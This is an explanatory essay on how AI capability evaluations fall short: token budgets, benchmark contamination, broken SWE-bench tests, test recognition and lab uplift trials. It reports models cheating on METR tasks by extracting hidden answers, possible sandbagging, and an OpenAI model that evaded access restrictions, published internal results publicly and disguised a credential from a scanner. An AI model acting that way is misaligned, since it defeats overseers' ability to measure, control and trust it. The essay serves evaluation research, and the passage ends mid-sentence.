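A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI estimates 80% time horizons for hacking with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that estimates made under this limit understate what models can do. AISI keeps the limit to compare new models with old ones, and because recent models succeed too often without the limit for AISI to calculate a horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt without it.

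AISI found that extra tokens lengthened newer models' hacking horizons by a larger factor, so the measured trend depends on the token limit even when every model has the same one. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At the frontier, the estimated horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

To illustrate the 60% figure, suppose an older model has a horizon of 15 minutes at the lower limit and 30 minutes at the higher one. Progress from this model to the frontier is then 3 doublings at the lower limit (from 15 minutes to 2 hours) and about 4.8 doublings at the higher limit (from 30 minutes to 14 hours), or 60% more in the same period.

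The Decoder's article *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the higher limit and 67 to 91 days at the lower. These rough ranges imply that the trend is about 70% to 80% steeper at the higher limit.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A 14-hour horizon exceeds the longest task in AISI's hacking suite, which takes 12 hours. AISI had earlier said that it was impossible to calculate horizons without the 2.5-million-token limit. Its newer estimates use a penalised fit, which keeps an estimate finite when a model succeeds at nearly everything, so the 60% figure depends partly on that choice.

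The result may not carry over to other fields. McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast each model's score rose with extra tokens once the model had begun to solve tasks, and correlated that rate with the model's release date. The correlation was 0.94 on the hacking exercises and 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but only 0.07 on Humanity's Last Exam and −0.07 on HealthBench. On the first three benchmarks, a developer who uses the current model to estimate how much a larger budget would raise the next version's score is likely to underestimate the increase.

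### Falling prices

Most users limit what they spend, so the number of tokens they get depends on the price. In the worked example, a user who can afford 10 million tokens per task gets a success rate of 50%. If the price falls to a tenth, the same money buys 100 million tokens and, if the trend continues, a success rate of 60%. A test at 10 million tokens would still give 50%, because the weights have not changed.

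*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a model needs about 10^1.4 ≈ 25 times as much inference compute to match one trained with ten times the compute. A 25-fold fall in the price of inference could therefore have about the same effect for a user as a tenfold larger training run, but only up to a point, because performance levelled off with enough tokens in every period MIRI examined.

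It is less clear how quickly the price of using any one model falls. METR quotes a finding by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that a fixed level of capability becomes dramatically cheaper over time, while frontier performance keeps getting more expensive. But a newer model is often the cheapest way to reach a given level, so the finding does not show that old models become cheaper at the same rate.

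For some dangerous tasks, the price of inference is already too low to be much of a barrier. AISI's hacking runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A developer who cleared that model based on the 5% result would be assuming that attackers won't spend about $10 per attempt. Price matters more for week-long tasks. At the same rate, an attempt that used a billion tokens would cost at least $200, and an attacker might need many attempts.

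## When developers and models respond to the test

Some results change because developers and models respond to the test. Developers train on material like it, and models recognise that they are being tested or find ways to score without doing the task. These changes are the closest to those in the Lucas critique, whereas a new scaffold or a larger budget can change a result even if nobody involved has seen the test.

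### Training on the test task

If a developer trains a model on a test's questions, the score partly measures memory. Researchers call this contamination and agree that it is a fault. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied a wider practice that they consider acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Developers train on the test task when they use their knowledge of what a test requires, without using its questions. For example, the developers of Qwen added instruction data to pre-training, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pre-training data by checking how different mixes affected benchmark scores.

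Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such practices around then. They then fitted this relation:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + lead × N

Here C is pre-training compute, r is the accuracy of guessing, and c marks the compute at which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so the lead is the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same compute. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

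Next, they fine-tuned every model on the same task data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead almost disappeared because the older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer models had already had similar training.

Most developers had not published their training data, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked this explanation by recreating the lead. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data and compared them with the originals. They also rewrote two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, to list four possible answers as MMLU does. Newer models had no significant lead on the usual versions, which score each answer by the probability the model assigns to it as a continuation of the text.

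| Comparison | Lead before equal fine-tuning (points) | Lead after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer over older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned copies over original older models, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuned copies over original older models, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer over older models, ARC with answers listed | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer over older models, HellaSwag with answers listed | 11.4 | 0.9 |

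The researchers also made the opposite change of format, removing the answer choices from MMLU, and the newer models' lead shrank from 6.8 points to 0.8. A model that had memorised MMLU questions would probably have kept some advantage in either format. The newer models therefore seem to have been better at multiple-choice tests without necessarily knowing more.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much the best scores at each level of compute had improved since November 2023. After all the models received equal fine-tuning, the improvement was about a sixth of what it had seemed. A forecaster who extended the unadjusted trend would have assumed a lasting gain in performance for a given amount of compute, when most of the apparent gain came from a change in how developers prepared their models.

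The consequence for a single model is less clear, because a model that has trained on many mathematics problems solves new ones better, and a user who needs them solved benefits from that. Equal fine-tuning shows what models can do after the same preparation, so it suits comparisons between training recipes but is a poor guide to how a model will perform as released.

Giving the models the same fine-tuning also made abilities show up with less pre-training compute. On MMLU, the older models originally began to beat random guessing at about 10²² operations. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰. An evaluator looking for warning signs in small models could therefore miss an ability that a modest amount of fine-tuning would bring out.

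These results come from base models released up to 2024, mostly before reasoning training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report similar effects on five more benchmarks and in 36 instruction and chat models. The remedy is harder to apply to today's leading closed models because outside evaluators usually cannot fine-tune them freely.

### Exposure and faulty tests in SWE-bench

*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) also distinguishes contamination from heavy training on the tested task. Developers can look for contamination by comparing their training data with the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 benchmark items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check can find copied or reworded problems, but it would not flag new problems of the same type,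 so it cannot measure heavy training on the tested task.

Outside evaluators rarely have the training data, so they query the finished model instead. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used this approach on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, some of whose answers come from well-known public code. OpenAI found two faults, one that raises scores and one that lowers them.

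Faulty tests lower scores. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the benchmark. Some tests required a particular implementation that the problem did not mention, such as a function with a specific name. Others checked for features that the problem had not asked for. A model that wrote a correct fix every time but could not guess these unstated requirements would score at most about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so part of the recent slowdown may have been due to faulty tests.

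Exposure to test problems during training raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement.

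The two faults do not simply cancel out. Exposure helps most on the problems with faulty tests, because a model that remembers the original fix also knows the hidden requirements. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months, so a higher score near the top of the scale may mean only that a model remembers more. OpenAI went further and concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software work. It did not estimate how many points exposure adds overall, so this conclusion goes somewhat beyond its evidence. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

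OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found much less contamination there. It withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This time the main problem was the tasks. AI agents and a researcher marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and engineers marked 249 in a separate review. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete fixes.

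The leading models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task and no broken one scores 70%. At least 10 points of the final score would then come from broken tasks, whether through lenient tests, good guesses or exposure. The main uncertainty is how much the models improved. Even if the final leading model passed every broken task and the initial one passed none, sound tasks would still account for 27 of the 57 points gained.

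Broken tasks can also make a result look more stable than it is. McFadyen and colleagues found that a larger token budget added only 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro, but some of the remaining failures may have been on tasks that the model could not solve with any budget.

### No clear contamination on AIME 2025

Contamination is not equally serious everywhere. Zhang and colleagues, who fitted the boundary curves in *Prescriptive Scaling*, looked for it in scores on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. Only models released after 6 February 2025 could have trained on its problems. All the models in the analysis came out after MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems, so any of them could have trained on that. If AIME contamination was common, the later models should do better on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores predict:

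logit(AIME score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × (1 if released after AIME 2025)

The logit of a score p is log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A positive γ means later models did better than expected. For example, a γ of 0.4 would raise an expected score of 50% to about 60%.

The estimated γ across 90 models was positive, but the p-value was 0.15, meaning chance alone would produce a shift at least this large about 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is no clear evidence of contamination, though they cannot rule out a modest effect. The method also would not detect anything that raised both scores equally, so developers could have trained extensively on the test task, competition mathematics, without producing a positive γ.

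### Scoring without doing the task

Models can also exploit flaws in a test while taking it. METR (2026) found this in June when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold.

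The estimate depends mainly on how METR counts these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The way cheating is scored can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at very long tasks. It succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in four and cheats in four. Its success rate is 2/10 = 20% if cheating counts as failure, 2/6 ≈ 33% if the cheating attempts are excluded, and 6/10 = 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last rate is above 50%, so the time horizon exceeds the length of these tasks only if cheating counts as success.

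METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably makes the estimate too low, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. It also depends on METR detecting the cheating. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do, and produces a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. It can also bias the result if the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard.

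The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Rewording an instruction could therefore change the estimate even if the weights stay the same. How well the estimate predicts Sol's performance elsewhere also depends on whether the new setting offers similar shortcuts.

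METR still had to judge how capable Sol was. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research work, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. The trend and the scores are a reasonable basis for a decision about one model. But because METR's judgement relied on the trend, it can't be used as evidence that the trend has continued.

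### How often models recognise a test

A model that recognizes a test might cheat or change its behavior in some other way. Researchers measure recognition by checking whether models mention unprompted that they are being tested, or by asking them directly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) treats the first measure as a lower bound, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. It treats the second as an upper bound, because a model that cannot identify a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted.

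Training can increase how often models mention testing. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied models' reasoning about how they are graded or overseen. OpenAI's version of their post reports that this reasoning increased during part of the capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, in capability evaluations as well as in alignment evaluations and games. The training was part of o3's development and, according to a passage quoted in a comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, came before any safety training. Developers can therefore increase this reasoning without intending to.

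A model can reason more about grading without cheating more. A critical reply, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, quotes a statement that successful reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting a flaw) stayed very low over the same period of training.

To measure how well models recognize tests when asked, Li and colleagues showed them transcripts of tests and of real use, then asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to an evaluation. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

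Across 12 models, recognition rates ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three closed model families, the newest model had the highest rate. A rate measured for one version is therefore likely to be too low for the next.

Some of this success may come from differences in transcript type. Chats made up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of those from real use, so a model that called every chat a test and every agent session real use would reach about 0.60. Scores also depend on which model wrote the transcript. When Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's real conversations, this accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, and all six judged those written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use. Even so, the average score for real conversations was about 0.5, so models often mistake real use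 for a test.

### The UK institute's check

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried to build a test environment that models could not distinguish from real use. They collected logs of AISI staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a model summarise the tasks. They then had models carry out the same tasks in a simulated version of Claude Code, where another model played the user and supplied the results of tool calls. They showed three Claude models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the evaluation.

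Most of the models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The simulation was therefore hard to tell from real use on ordinary coding work, at least for these models and compared with one institute's logs.

However, when Souly and colleagues used the same environment to test whether models would sabotage safety research, all three models could still tell the transcripts from real use, often because the situation was unusually sensitive. Without being asked, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases with reasoning off and 17.1% with it on. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3% of cases, respectively.

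Souly and colleagues distinguish clues in the environment, such as an implausible tool result, from clues in the task itself. Evaluators can remove environmental clues by making a simulation more realistic, but task clues are harder to remove from capability tests because an exam question is recognizable in any environment. On some of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined, three leading models gave average scores above 0.83.

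### Recognition and measured capability

If a model recognizes a test but solves a problem without cheating, its success is still good evidence of ability, because knowing that a problem comes from a test does not make a model able to solve it. The score becomes misleading if the model uses that knowledge to cheat or deliberately underperforms. To find out whether recognition changes a score, evaluators would have to give the model the same tasks with and without the clues and compare the results. The recognition rates above do not include that comparison. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's behavior changed when researchers altered its internal signals of recognition, but these concerned safety-related behavior, not capability.

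Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is a greater problem for the argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. That argument assumes that a model with the ability would pass the test. If the model fails on purpose, repeating the test will not reveal the error. Asking the model whether it recognises the test may not help either, since it could answer that dishonestly too. Li and colleagues say that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested whether models answer such questions honestly.

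Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in the models they tested, but could not rule out that a model would commit sabotage only when it was highly confident it would not be caught. METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI detected and reported it, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies. METR might become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehavior, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. It says a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle this, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

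## From the test to real use

Even when a test is sound and a model performs as well as it can, the conditions of real use differ from those of the test. A person usually sets the task and acts on the answer, the goal may be vague, and days may pass before anyone learns whether the advice was right. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that evaluators rarely check benchmarks against the outcomes they are supposed to represent. A few studies, mostly in biology and software, have measured such outcomes directly.

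### What changes in use

The person using the model can make the result better or worse. An expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a novice may do neither.

Vague goals usually lower performance. OpenAI noted in its second audit of coding benchmarks that real software issues often come from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the written description may leave out details a solver needs. In real use, a model can sometimes ask for them. Slow feedback also lowers performance. Someone growing cells, for example, may wait days to see that a step has failed. Lab results may also be hard to interpret. OpenAI warns in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that benchmarks built from images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

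Longer runs, like larger token budgets, let a model finish more, but they also give it more time to lose track of its instructions. Wider access to tools and the internet tends to raise performance. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 helped design more than 36,000 experiments for a robotic laboratory. The project cut the cost of making one protein to 40% below the previous best. The biggest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 access to the internet, a computer and data-analysis tools. The team improved two of the biological ingredients at the same time, so it is unknown how much of that improvement was due to the tools.

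Running several copies of a model helped on the packing puzzle described earlier but not in the machine-learning competitions. The interface can also matter. Evaluators often query models through an API, a connection meant for programs, and *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) concludes that the resulting scores may not hold for someone using the chatbot.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

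The largest public trial of this kind comes from Active Site, a non-profit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed.

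The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without models and 27% with them, which would have meant about 21 successes in the model group instead of four. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial is good evidence against the large effect forecasters expected, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

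There were some signs of a smaller benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059), and the group with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

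### The same generation of models on biology benchmarks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison using computer-based tests and many of the same models. Novices with models did better than those without on seven of eight benchmarks. The table shows two of these results alongside those of the laboratory trial.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
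|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (troubleshooting questions) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (questions) | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Cell culture in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Core sequence in the laboratory | 6.6% | 5.2% |

On both question sets, assisted novices also beat experts who had only the internet (22.2% and 31.0%). But only ten people answered the question sets in this study, so the scores may depend heavily on who those ten were. The headline result is that models made novices "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

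Novices using models scored lower on two biology benchmarks than the best model did alone, so some of the models' ability was lost even before any laboratory work. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% and the novices scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. Novices did better than the best model on Humanity's Last Exam (27.8% against 21.1%), though a few of them had found its questions posted online. A model's own score may therefore overestimate what a novice will achieve with it, even on the same questions.

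### Was it the hands or the advice?

One explanation for the laboratory result is that bench skills are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Another explanation is that novices used the models badly. For instance, two-fifths of those with access never uploaded an image. But Hong and colleagues found that heavier users did no better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have helped.

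*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a later article on joint work by SecureBio and RAND, points to a third cause. It draws on participants' chats and notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments, which takes only a computer. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, the trial recorded 56 as having asked for the right ones. But many had asked for several fragments, and the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong assembly method.

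That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded at the bench, a rate of ≈ 41% compared with the 12/56 ≈ 21% implied by the original records. The 29 may have been more careful than the others, who might have failed at the bench anyway. Still, wrong advice explains some failures that looked like a lack of manual skill. A benchmark could have included this step, so part of the gap between test and trial came from the choice of test questions.

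Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. They think a new trial might find a larger effect, but nobody has published one yet. Other evidence still suggests that laboratory work is a bottleneck. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it with laboratory work.

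### Experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial with software developers, run in early 2025. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own, so models with respectable benchmark scores could still slow experienced developers down.

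METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable because participants had changed their behavior. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

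Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 60% of the time on three of them and nothing on the rest. The average saving is 3 × 60 / 10 = 18%. If she withholds two of the three tasks where AI helps, the experiment covers only eight tasks, and the measured average saving is 60 / 8 = 7.5%. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates probably understate the speed-up.

This is close to what Lucas described. People adapted to the new tools, and this changed the relation that the experiment was measuring. The problem may already have existed to some extent in the first trial, since one participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* about also holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

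METR (2026) has also surveyed people about how much AI speeds them up, which is less demanding and doesn't require forbidding anyone to use AI. But METR warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The developers who thought they had saved 20% are an example.

### Code that passes the tests

The developer trials measured people and models together. METR (2026) tested models' own work against a human standard. It asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five models had written for issues from SWE-bench Verified. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch (accept it into the project) without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

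Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to allow for this, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get 34/68 = 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still an average of 24 percentage points lower than under the automated tests. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

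Some patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The models had one attempt and could not revise their patches in response to comments, as a human contributor normally would. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do, and expects better prompting to close some of it.

OpenAI found that many SWE-bench tests can reject correct solutions. METR had maintainers review a small set of patches that failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one of them. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI concentrated on problems that a model often failed and asked whether the tests could reject a good fix, while METR checked how often the tests had rejected one. In METR's sample, lenient tests distorted the scores more than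 strict ones.

The evidence that maintainers' standards also change the trend across models is much weaker. The adjusted acceptance rate rose more slowly than the benchmark score, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). A forecaster can be fairly confident that these benchmark scores overpredicted acceptance, but not that the gap was widening.

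### Scores and outcomes across models

With enough models, an evaluator can check whether higher scores go with better outcomes. A plain correlation can mislead, because better models tend to do better at everything. The partial correlation removes the part that a third variable explains:

r(score, outcome | general) = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²) × (1 − r₂₃²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the benchmark score and the outcome, and r₁₃ and r₂₃ are their correlations with general ability. Suppose r₁₂ is high, at 0.8, and the other two are both 0.9. The partial correlation is (0.8 − 0.81) / 0.19 ≈ −0.05, so the benchmark score would add almost nothing to a prediction of the outcome based on a general score.

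*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) applies this kind of test to benchmarks of common sense, controlling for model size, model family and results on other benchmarks. It finds that corrected versions of these benchmarks mostly rank models in the same order as the originals and do not predict performance on other tasks much better. Fixing faulty questions may therefore do little to improve predictive validity. However, the study measures outcomes on other language tasks, which are quite different from the results people get at work.

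*One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that, for benchmarks of economically valuable work, structural tests of validity, which examine how scores relate to one another, disagree with predictive tests. An evaluator who checks only one kind could be misled. Old benchmarks also stop predicting differences between models once every model passes. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison et al., 2026) reports that many biology tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that may matter most for risk.

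No study compares many models' scores with outcomes such as experiments completed or patches merged. METR's review of patches comes closest, but it covers only five models, which is too few for a useful partial correlation.

### What OpenAI saw in internal use

In these studies, the test mostly made models look more useful than they proved to be. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. In one case it spent about an hour finding a way around restrictions on outside access, then published its results on a public site although it had been told to share them only internally. In another, it disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

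It is easy to confuse a missed capability with a missed tendency here. Finding a way past the restrictions took ability, but the model also showed a tendency by doing so without permission. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle, and they may have been unable to get past it or just stopped trying sooner. Evaluators could have tested the new model's ability by asking it to get out and giving it several hours, though a short test might have missed it. Neither test would measure the tendency, because a model that escapes on request is only following instructions. To observe the tendency, evaluators need long, realistic tasks in which breaking a rule would help and nobody has suggested it.

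A model can also appear disobedient because it lacks a capability. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. Forgetting can't explain the disguised credential, however, because the model wrote explicitly that it was trying to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole run instead of judging each action separately. The company also replayed some of the earlier situations, though it could not recreate them exactly. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company then restored limited access. OpenAI gives no rates, so readers can't tell how common the conduct was. The account supports OpenAI's policy of gradual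 release, but it also includes the unflattering admission that the company's own tests had failed.

### How long a trial stays current

A randomised trial gives better evidence about real use than a benchmark, but it covers one group of people with one generation of models. In a post on lessons from the biology trial, METR (2026) notes that AI developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. A participant in METR's first developer trial thought it would be a mistake to still cite its result three months later.

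Most of the likely changes would raise the effect, as models improve, people learn to use them, and other companies build tools around them. Some could lower it, for example if maintainers set stricter standards as more AI-written code arrives. The comparison group changes too. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search engines to keep their control group free of AI, and METR found developers increasingly unwilling to work without it.

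A trial's result also depends on how well the participants use the model, so a trial with novices may understate the risk from more skilled users. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

METR's post proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers apply to each model in between. It acknowledges that this suits only releases that a developer can later restrict. Finding people to run the trials is a bigger obstacle than cost, since the first one took four people more than a year. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between the estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and adding another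 model to a trial is cheap once the participants are in place.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a different result, a fivefold effect in a future repeat of the trial, with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. But two trials a year would give evaluators only four pairs of benchmark scores and measured outcomes after two years, too few to tell a real change in the relation between the two from chance.

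## Statistical tests for breaks in capability trends

Developers release models far more often than anyone completes a randomised trial, so trends across models give forecasters more data. Several of these trends seem to have sped up since 2024. Economists call such a change a structural break, a change in the coefficients of a statistical relation at some date or level. They have standard tests for distinguishing a break from chance variation.

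### The Chow test

Gregory Chow proposed the usual test for a break at a known date in 1960. It compares one line through all the data with two separate lines, one for each side of the date. To measure how badly a line fits, a statistician adds up the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. This total is the residual sum of squares, or RSS. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so what matters is whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

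F = [(RSS_pooled − RSS_1 − RSS_2)/k] / [(RSS_1 + RSS_2)/(n − 2k)]

Here n is the number of points and k is the number of coefficients in each line (2 for a straight line, the intercept and the slope). The top of the fraction is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the bottom estimates the remaining noise.

Suppose a forecaster has the logarithm of the time horizon for 12 models, some released before a new training method and some after it. A single line leaves an RSS of 6.0, while the two separate lines leave 1.0 and 1.4. Then

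F = [(6.0 − 1.0 − 1.4)/2] / [(1.0 + 1.4)/(12 − 4)] = 1.8/0.3 = 6.0

For straight lines, the probability of getting an F at least this large when nothing has changed is

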